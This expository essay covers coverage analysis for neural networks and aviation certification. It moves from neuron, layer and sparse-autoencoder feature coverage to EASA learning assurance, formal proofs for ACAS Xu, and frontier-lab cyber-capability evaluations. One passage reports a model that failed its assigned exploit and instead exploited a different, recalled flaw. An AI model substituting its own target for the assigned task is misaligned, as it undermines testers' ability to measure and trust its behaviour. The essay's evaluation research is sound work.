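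Finding those inputs would be the harder part, since exactly one of the 50,000 neurons must change sign between the two inputs of a pair. A program can change the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but it can't change text by less than a character. Odena and Goodfellow add that the definitions depend on relu and on neatly stacked layers. They see no obvious way to extend the definitions to attention or residual networks, which are both standard in language models.

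An example from Sun and colleagues shows a more basic difficulty. Neurons a, b and c feed into a fourth neuron, which computes the sum 2a − 7b + c.

| Input | a | b | c | 2a − 7b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

The sum inside a was positive for x₁ and negative for x₂, so a changed sign. The other two neurons kept their signs, and the fourth neuron changed sign. The two inputs therefore cover the pair of a and the fourth neuron, but a did not cause the fourth neuron's change. If a had dropped to 0 and b had stayed at 0, the result would have been 0, which still counts as positive. The −14 comes entirely from b, which grew from 0 to 2 without changing sign.

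A neuron can change the outcome while keeping its sign, whereas a condition in a program cannot change the outcome while keeping its value. Sign-sign coverage therefore does not establish that a neuron made a difference on its own, which was the reason for borrowing from MC/DC.

### Whole layers

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, think the neuron is the wrong unit because the neurons in a layer work together, and one that falls below a threshold can still affect the result. Their measure, NLC ("neural coverage"), treats the whole layer as the unit. It reflects how widely the activations in a layer vary over the test set and how they vary together.

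The covariance of two neurons is positive if their activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of NLC, gives the formula for a layer with m neurons:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

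For the fan, the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 give an NLC of 0.14. Adding the input 10 raises it to 17.6, although neuron coverage was already 100% after the input 1.5. NLC can therefore keep rising as the tests become more varied, even after neuron coverage has reached its maximum. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC increases with the diversity of a test set in nine networks that handle images or text.

But NLC has no maximum. A tester can't tell from a score of 17.6 whether the tests are nearly complete or have hardly begun, or which parts they missed. *TensorFuzz* has the same limitation. Its program alters inputs at random and keeps a new input if the activations it produces are farther than a chosen distance from those of every input kept so far. This is a sensible way to collect varied tests, but an engineer looking for unintended functionality needs particular gaps to investigate. These measures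 describe the activations better but no longer identify such gaps.

### Features as units

Features may offer both. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Suppose texts about cooking activate two neurons in the ratio 2 to 1, and texts about chess activate them in the ratio 1 to 2. Tests about cooking alone would cover both neurons, so neuron coverage would not reveal that chess was missing. A measure that counted directions would reveal it, because an activation of (4, 2) is twice the cooking direction, (2, 1), and contains none of the chess direction, (1, 2).

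In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how it works. Let x be the list of activations in one layer while the model processes a piece of text. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature, and then tries to rebuild x from z. In a common version, training reduces this error:

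error = |x − x̂|² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is small if x̂ is close to the original list. The second is small if most of the numbers in z are zero, and the constant λ sets the weight of this term. The trained autoencoder therefore describes each piece of text with only a few features, although the dictionary may contain many thousands.

The features have no names at first. To name one, researchers give a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and others in which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they can have a language model mark which texts in another sample fit the description, and compare those marks with the feature's activations. Features named this way include "Byzantine Empire", "Can't answer" and "Something that ends in 'it'".

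In two large evaluations, sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods, and often worse, at detecting a given concept in a text or making a model write about it, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give them lower priority. Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists concepts that nobody had to name beforehand.

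If they are right, this strengthens the case for feature coverage. A company can test for a capability it already suspects its model has, such as writing computer viruses, but it needs a coverage measure for the capabilities it hasn't thought of.

### Measuring feature coverage

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, calculate coverage from features to choose training data. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest activation anywhere in the text exceeds a threshold. The researchers take a large reference collection of texts for some task, such as detecting abusive language. They then compare a smaller dataset with it:

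feature activation coverage = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the reference collection)

A language model decides which features are relevant to the task. If the reference collection activates 80 of these and the dataset activates 60 of those 80, coverage is 75%. The researchers then have a language model write examples that activate the 20 missing features. The correlation between coverage and performance after training was 0.95. For following instructions, 2,000 of these examples worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method.

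This suggests that the missing features were related to what the model could learn. But the evidence is about training data, and a set of examples can be good for training without being a thorough test.

The same subtraction could find gaps in a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The benchmark would replace the dataset, and a large sample of real conversations would replace the reference collection. The missing features would then indicate what users bring up but the benchmark leaves out. A tester could read the names of these features and write questions about them, which nobody can do with an uncovered neuron.

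The formula would need two changes to find unrequested capabilities, though. Li and colleagues leave out features irrelevant to the task, and a capability that nobody requested will often be irrelevant to every stated task. The formula also ignores any feature that is inactive in the reference collection, so a subject that neither users nor testers have ever raised does not appear as a gap.

Testers could avoid both problems by dividing by the number of features in the whole dictionary. But some of those features might never activate on any text. They would resemble dead code, and somebody would have to confirm that they are dead. The dictionary can also omit part of what a model computes, and even complete coverage would then miss that part.

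### What a new version adds

Developers could also start from what has changed. Suppose the oven's maker releases a new version to add a child lock. A reviewer compares the two programs line by line and checks which request calls for each difference. The lines for the child lock pass. If the two-button routine is also new, the reviewer will find that no request calls for it, whether or not any test runs it.

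Line-by-line comparison doesn't work for weights, because further training can change all of them slightly. Model diffing is the attempt to compare two models in more meaningful terms, and a crosscoder is one tool for it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations on the same text with a single list of features, z. It rebuilds each model's activations separately from this list, so each feature has one direction for the old model and another for the new one.

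During training, the penalty on a feature grows with the lengths of both directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, its direction for the old model shrinks towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort the features by a ratio:

r = (length in the new model) / (length in the old model + length in the new model)

A feature with r near 1 is new, one with r near 0.5 belongs to both models, and one with r near 0 has disappeared.

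Suppose that a company trains its model further to improve its answers to medical questions. Along with the expected new features for symptoms and drug doses, the model might develop an unexpected one for texts about avoiding detection. A reviewer could then ask which part of the training produced that feature and whether anyone wanted it. This resembles the backward trace of a change, in which the reviewer starts from something in the product and looks for the request that justifies it, without waiting for a test to expose it.

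The comparison has limits. The penalty might shrink a weak direction in the old model to nothing, making an old feature look new. The new model might also put an old feature to a new use, which would add nothing to the list. Tracing a change also doesn't account for what the old version already contained. In aviation, engineers could have traced the old version as well, but nobody has traced the first model in a series, so every later model inherits its unexamined features.

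### A request for every unit

Whichever unit we choose, we still need to link it to a request. Trace data provides this link for code, but a neuron has nothing similar, and a feature has only a description.

The number of features doesn't rule out adding the links by hand, at least for small models. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) used published dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 138,000 features, made for models much smaller than today's leading ones. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 32,000 features would need about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. That would be expensive but conceivable, whereas no one could review billions of weights this way.

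But the reviewer would often not know what to write. Some features respond to several unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues show one that is active in passages about fish-spawning areas, alimony payments and alarm clocks. Other features have a clear meaning but no particular purpose. A feature for words ending in "it" may play a small part in thousands of tasks. If the reviewer linked it to all of them, the feature would count as justified no matter what else it did.

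A feature with one clear meaning can still serve both a requested and an unrequested function. Peng and colleagues list one called "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia", two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed. It might well be active both when a model warns somebody not to mix them and when it explains how to make the gas. The developers asked for the warning, so the reviewer could trace the feature to a valid request, and a test of the warning would cover it. The reviewer would then miss the instructions, just as they would miss the two-button shortcut if the programmer had put it inside the door routine. To tell the two functions apart, the reviewer would have to record what the model does with the feature in each case and find an equally specific request for it.

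## The view that a narrowly defined function can replace coverage

Aviation authorities are prepared to accept a network whose parts nobody can trace if its developers define its function narrowly, control its training data and show that it performs well on new data. They have not looked for a better unit of coverage.

The fan network shows why this might work. It gave an impossible speed of −8 for a sensor reading of 10. Its makers could declare that the network is only for readings from 0 to 2, and add a line of ordinary code that sets the fan to half speed for any reading outside that range. The network would then never receive a 10, so its output for that reading would no longer matter.

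The range from 0 to 2 is a very simple operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. The domain for a camera system that detects other aircraft might cover altitude, time of day, weather and types of aircraft.

Slides from the safety assessment firm exida list requirements tracing and code coverage among techniques that are "not directly applicable" to typical AI models. The domain, meaning the conditions that the system was built to handle, is supposed to make up for part of this loss. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can't trace an output to a requirement, but can show that it arose within the domain.

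### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The agency developed the main procedure with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, in two joint projects called CoDANN. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and applies it to a camera system that detects other aircraft.

Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements through design to code, and back up through tests to the finished system. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the camera system, the steps would be roughly these:

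1. Engineers use ordinary aviation methods to decide what the network has to do. For example, it might have to detect small aircraft within three kilometres in daylight.
2. They collect and label pictures that fit these requirements, and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Before training, they choose the measures of success, the network designs to try, the method for selecting among them, and the hardware and software for training.
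4. They train several networks, compare them on the validation set and pick the best.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set. The safety assessors receive the results, including the cases in which the network failed.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the speed and memory use of the converted network, and whether it still performs as well as the original.
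8. Independent reviewers check that the engineers used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers test the whole system against its requirements, again by ordinary methods.

The engineers must not use the test set in steps 3 and 4. If they pick the network that does best on the test pictures, its score on those pictures will probably be better than its performance in the air.

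The backward trace runs from the network to its training data and from the data to the requirements, but none of these steps links a weight or a neuron to a requirement. A reviewer may find, for example, that a picture is in the training set because the requirements mention hazy weather. But the network can learn something from that picture other than what the engineers intended. If nearly all the pictures with aircraft also contained clouds, the network might report traffic in an empty, cloudy sky, even though every picture traced to a valid requirement.

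### What the process does about unintended behaviour

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA names "robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" as one of the main challenges for its guidance. A network is robust if it still performs well when its inputs are noisy or unusual. Cima and colleagues want the evaluation in step 5 to cover "generalizability (performance guarantees) and failure cases". These checks show how well the network performs its intended function, but not whether it also performs another.

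This difference matters less for the camera system, because the network can only report that there is an aircraft at a certain place or that there is none. Any unintended behaviour must therefore be a wrong report, either a false detection or a missed aircraft, and comparing the reports with the correct answers can expose it. An oven with a secret two-button routine, by contrast, could pass every test of its door without the routine being discovered.

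The comparison still has to include the right pictures. A network generalises if its performance carries over to inputs it did not learn from. For a finished network and n independent test inputs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the following guarantee, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

|error rate in the test − error rate in operation| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, the two rates differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. But this holds only if the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures the camera will take in flight, which is why so much of the work in the process goes into the domain and the data. The guarantee also covers only the average error. If a pattern on a wing makes the network miss an aircraft, but occurs only once in a million pictures, it will hardly affect the error rate.

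The methods for checking the data are still immature. In a two-year project for EASA that ended in 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried out many methods for judging whether a dataset is complete, meaning that it covers the whole domain, and representative, meaning that it contains each kind of case in realistic proportions. Their *MLEAP Final Report* identifies more than fifteen factors that influence this judgement. None of the methods could isolate even a few of these factors, and all gave "fuzzy" results that an expert had to interpret. They also found that some theoretical measures of generalisation, calculated from the size of the weights, get worse when actual generalisation gets better.

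EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes to the developer, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that how to achieve the agency's objectives is an open question.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA has no binding rules for machine learning yet. It describes the 2024 concept paper as a set of usable objectives, not as "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products that the existing rules don't fully cover.

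The agency published a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. It also deals with operations where the human user is far away or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA made its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, setting out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first proposal or publish the second.

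A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, G-34/WG-114, is also preparing an industry standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. It is intended to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The drafts concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples and stop changing before they enter service. EASA's 2024 paper listed the standard as work in progress, and the programme that EASA (2025) issued for its AI conference that August included a talk on the group's work.

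The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance.

EASA does not seem to have excluded language models merely because they are general. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes Proposed Issue 03 as placing artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". But the essay takes this term to mean a hypothetical machine that can do anything, and says that the draft includes today's large language models. EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention the exclusion. Neither does a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities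 in September, which lists large language models among the emerging technologies to discuss at its next conference. According to the essay, however, the guidance covers systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, so an applicant would have to give a language model such a job.

### Proof in place of tests

Aviation had an alternative to structural coverage before it had to deal with neural networks. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. A proof covers every input at once and doesn't execute the program, so structural coverage doesn't apply to it.

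For the fan network, the proof takes two lines. The speed y must lie between 0 and 1 for every reading x between 0 and 2.

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off, so y = x.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x.

In both cases, y is between 0 and 1, so the network meets its requirement for every reading in the domain, including those nobody has tested.

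But a proof that the program meets its requirements doesn't reveal unintended functionality, so DO-333 imposes four conditions on developers who replace tests in this way:

| Condition | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Full coverage of each requirement | The proof deals with the whole requirement, and every assumption behind it is justified |
| A complete set of requirements | The requirements state an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output |
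| No unintended data flow | Outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements say they depend on |
| No unexplained extraneous code | Somebody has looked for code without a requirement, including dead and deactivated code, and dealt with it |

The fan proof assumes that x lies between 0 and 2. The extra line of ordinary code justifies this assumption, so the fan satisfies the first condition.

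It fails the second. The requirement gives a permitted range of speeds but not the right speed for each reading, so a fan that never turned would also satisfy it. With the actual network, the fan speeds up as the reading rises to 1, then slows down and stops at 2. If the sensor measures the temperature of a motor, the fan switches off when the motor is hottest. The proof is correct even though nobody asked for this behaviour.

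To satisfy the condition, the developers would have to write down the right speed for every reading. They might decide that y should equal x up to 1 and stay at 1 above that. The network would fail that requirement, because it gives 0.5 for a reading of 1.5. A complete set of requirements turns unintended functionality into an ordinary error, which a proof or a test can detect without anyone tracing the neurons.

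A general-purpose language model couldn't meet the second condition, since nobody can state the required answer to every possible prompt. The third would also be hard to meet, because any word in the prompt can affect every word of the answer, and users rely on this. Engineers working on an ordinary program can check that the cabin lights don't affect the brakes.

### An argument about what was not required

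The Overarching Properties are a more recent proposal, which people from industry, research and the certification authorities developed together. They wanted to reduce the many objectives in aviation standards to a few properties that any approved product should have. Holloway explains the three they settled on in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

- Intent: the developers' definition of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
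- Correctness: the product does what that definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: whatever part of the product the definition does not require has "no unacceptable impact".

Innocuity addresses the same problem as structural coverage but doesn't prescribe a method. DO-178C requires developers to remove extraneous code. Under innocuity, they could keep it if they can argue convincingly that its effects are acceptable. This might be easy for a forgotten routine that blinks a light, but it would be impossible for the fan that stops when the motor is hottest.

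This suits neural networks better than a rule about code, because it is sometimes possible to argue about effects without knowing which weights cause them. Suppose Daedalean's engineers had started from a general image network that could also recognise faces. They wouldn't have asked for that ability, and they might not know which weights produce it. But if the finished system can only output the positions of aircraft, the ability to recognise faces cannot do much harm.

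A language model outputs text or commands to other programs, and either can do almost anything a person with a keyboard can do. An argument for innocuity would have to consider what each of the model's unrequested capabilities might lead to. Somebody would first have to find those capabilities, which was the purpose of coverage analysis.

### A network that replaces a table

The strongest case for the narrow approach comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version looks up its advice in a very large table, using seven inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table has a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: no turn, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right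 turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The table scores five possible pieces of advice for each of about 120 million situations. These 600 million or so scores take up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for the computer in a drone. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with neural networks that approximate the scores. A later version uses 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous pieces of advice. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes 13,305 weights and constants. Together, the networks contain about 600,000 numbers, roughly a thousandth as many as the table.

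This is the reverse of the horn table, because the data came first and engineers know what every entry should be. Galibert and colleagues, who used ACAS Xu as one of their test cases, describe the aim as a model that can "completely fit" the table.

Let T(s, a) be the table's score for advice a in situation s, and let N(s, a) be the network's score. The network deviates from the table in situation s if N and T are lowest for different advice. A computer that checked 100,000 situations a second would check the whole table in 20 minutes and list every deviation. Engineers could then examine each one, as they would a gap in coverage.

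A real drone will usually be in a situation that lies between two entries, and there are far too many such situations to test. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses proof instead. The program takes a property that the network should have and searches a stated range of inputs for one that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds everywhere in that range.

The search works like the two-line proof for the fan. Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to simple linear formulas, which standard methods can solve. The fan had only two cases within its domain, but a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰, so the program puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. Many neurons never need a split.

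Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that the score for "no turn" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The program proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. A related property is that "no turn" never has the worst of the five scores in such a situation. The researchers tested 36 networks for this property, and 35 violated it.

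For each violation, the program gives an input that produces it, which is far more useful to an engineer than a neuron that no test has activated. But four proofs didn't finish, even though the networks are small. The program also calculates with rounded numbers, and rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong. Finally, the ten properties leave much of the networks' behaviour unspecified, and a set that specified all of it would have to be as detailed as the table.

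Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) describe a practical compromise in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design uses the networks where checks have shown that the advice is acceptable and parts of the original table everywhere else, so the networks can be imperfect as long as the engineers know where.

All this depends on having a few inputs with limited ranges, five possible outputs and a right answer for every situation. A language model has none of these. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no table contains the right answers to them.

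### Models without an operating envelope

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, concluded in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the risk of a model's answer without knowing where people will use the model. Engineers assess risk by asking what could go wrong in a particular setting, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The same false answer about the dose of a drug might lose somebody a point in a pub quiz or kill a patient in a hospital.

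Developers of general models don't define an operating envelope, the set of uses and conditions for which the model is fit. Khlaaf argues that this makes evaluating the models' safety intractable, because the possible uses, and therefore the possible harms, are too numerous. She proposes that developers borrow the operational design domain from self-driving cars and assess a model separately for each defined use. Her criticism applies to the first step of the argument behind DO-178C. Nobody can write a complete list of safety requirements for a model without knowing what it is for, and without requirements there is no standard for judging whether the software is correct.

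One objection is that users want general-purpose models. People use one model to translate a letter, plan a holiday and debug a program, and they often find uses the developer never thought of. A model limited to an approved list of functions would lose much of its value, even if it were safer.

I think the reply is right about what people want, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf. She claims that a certain kind of evidence is missing, and demand for a product isn't evidence of its safety. A better reply would be that some general tools are acceptable without an operating envelope because somebody checks their output. EASA's September 2026 paper takes this view of tools in aviation, where a tool may not need qualification if its users verify all its output independently. An engineer could have a language model draft the code for the cockpit horn and then put that code through the whole of DO-178C.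 If the model added an unrequested "service" condition, MC/DC would find it.

This works only when the person who receives the output can check it. People often ask a model a question because they don't know the answer. And if someone asks for a computer virus, checking that it works makes matters worse.

Developers could also keep the general model and narrow the product's function. An airline might offer its mechanics an assistant that answers only maintenance questions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 leaves room for ready-made language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. The airline could define the domain, collect representative questions and measure how often the assistant answers correctly.

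The underlying model would still have all its other capabilities, unless the developers managed to remove them. To block them, the airline would need a check like the line of code that protects the fan. That line only has to compare a number with 0 and 2, but a filter for the assistant would have to judge what a question is about, and the subject alone may not show whether the assistant should answer. A mechanic may ask about mixing bleach and ammonia to avoid the toxic gas, while someone else may ask because they want to make it.

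## The view that unrequested capabilities must be looked for in behaviour

An airline that wants a safe maintenance assistant has to know what the underlying model could do before it decides what to block. AI companies and government institutes find this out by giving a model tasks and seeing whether it succeeds. They look for the few abilities that could cause great damage, rather than trying to account for everything the model can do. For example, they don't need to investigate an unrequested ability to rewrite a tax form as a sonnet.

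OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states the premise behind this approach, which is that there are only "a limited number of AI capabilities that could pose new risks of severe harm". The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the premise is right, testers can start from these harms and test the model for capabilities that could cause them, without needing a unit of coverage or a narrowly defined function.

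### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's assessment of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how this works for cyber attacks.

OpenAI began with the harm a capability could cause. It tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria: someone can describe how the capability would lead to the harm, it is possible to test for the capability, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it in the same way, and the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualified were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. For each, the company writes a threat model, which describes the possible harms, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves it.

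OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three catastrophic scenarios for cyber attacks. An attacker might develop a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disrupt industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, or break into the international financial system at a cost of billions. The assessors asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. They also considered harmful actions the model might take without being asked.

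Next came the threshold, which OpenAI had written in April 2025, long before it had results for Astra. An exploit is a way of taking advantage of a flaw in software, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help
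- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

The tasks came from several sources. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 points for each. It gives few points for only reaching the faulty code and all 16 for being able to run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, but it may have recalled some of the answers from its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from the following year, and exploited that instead. So OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days in the process.

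Other tests gave these results:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
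| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, though in a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

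The evidence leaves room to disagree about whether this met the threshold. The wording requires "many" well-protected systems, and the experts had tried two. The security company Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber, saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges. The threshold includes no number that would decide the question, and the framework leaves it to "holistic judgment". OpenAI judged that Astra had met the threshold. A company that waits for proof about "many" systems will probably get that proof too late to act on it.

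On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, using essentially the 2025 wording of the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

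### What a government institute adds

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies but doesn't decide on their release. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level exercises. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025.

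Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

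The network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. In "Cooling Tower", a second simulation representing industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office computers before it reached the industrial part. A month later, a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

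Tests for dangerous capabilities become outdated quickly, because they stop being informative once every new model passes them. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, though it isn't clear whether they mark a new trend. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because its models had become too good at them. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can run the same test of a warning horn for thirty years because the requirement stays the same.

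### A trace in one direction

The path from a scenario to a threshold to a test is a forward trace. We can write it as a matrix, as we did for the oven:

| Feared harm | Capability that could cause it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on critical infrastructure | Exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Browser and operating-system trials |
| Release of a new pathogen | Designing dangerous changes to a virus | Predicting which cells a virus can enter |
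| none | An ability nobody has thought of | none |

A reviewer can use the first two rows to check that each feared harm has a test, but could not write the third row from this material without already knowing about the ability. For the oven, the backward trace started from the code, which lists everything that was built. A trained model has no such list, so the table would only contain rows for harms that somebody already feared.

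Developers may not fully test even the harms they fear. OpenAI tracks nuclear weapons less closely than cyber attacks, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its tracked categories because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now deals with them mainly through rules on how people may use its products. Whether or not these decisions were right, OpenAI considered each capability and recorded its reasons, as the safety assessors do with a derived requirement, but this is impossible for a capability that nobody has thought of.

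OpenAI saw this problem early. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, provided for a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns" and add new categories of risk as they emerged. The 2025 version describes a broad risk assessment that draws on internal research, outside experts and governments. A wider group may well think of more harms than one team would, but it is still adding to the list of harms in the left-hand column of the matrix.

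A test's scoring can also hide capabilities the testers weren't looking for. ExploitGym, another test used on Astra, contains 869 known flaws. The model gets credit only if it exploits the intended flaw, so breaking in through a different one counts as a failure. This is a sensible way to measure one skill, but the break-ins through other flaws may be more interesting than the ones that earn credit.

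### Coverage of what somebody wrote down

A recent measure called prompt coverage applies coverage analysis to software that language models write. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) ask which of the requirements in the prompt (the written instructions for a program) the tests check.

One of their examples is a prompt for a program that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the model leaves out the last requirement. A single ordinary test, such as n = 1 and m = 5, runs every line of the faulty program, so statement coverage is complete. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 would reveal the mistake, but it runs no new lines, so a statement coverage tool would treat it as redundant.

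To match tests with requirements, Tambon and colleagues use a second language model and measure how surprised it is by a test. The measure is the prediction error from training, averaged over the n pieces of text in test T, given the requirements R:

H(T | R) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(piece i | earlier pieces, R)

They then make the model pay more attention to one requirement, Rᵢ, and measure again. The test covers that requirement if the surprise falls by enough:

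H(T | R with extra attention to Rᵢ) − H(T | R) < τ

The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative, to allow for noise. Suppose that τ is −0.1 and the surprise at the test with n = 7 and m = 5 is 0.9. If extra attention to the third requirement lowers it to 0.6, the change is −0.3 and the test covers that requirement. If extra attention to the rounding rule raises it to 1.0, the test does not cover that one. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. (In practice, because long tests give unreliable values, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measure its surprise at the answer "yes".)

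The measure helped a small language model write better tests. When Tambon and colleagues showed the model which requirements were uncovered, its tests detected 49% of the faults in one collection of programs and 57% in another. When they showed it the uncovered lines of code instead, its tests detected 18% and 24%. The tests based on lines of code still caught nine faults that the requirement-based tests missed. All the programs were short exercises with clear instructions, so the method may do worse on a long, vague document.

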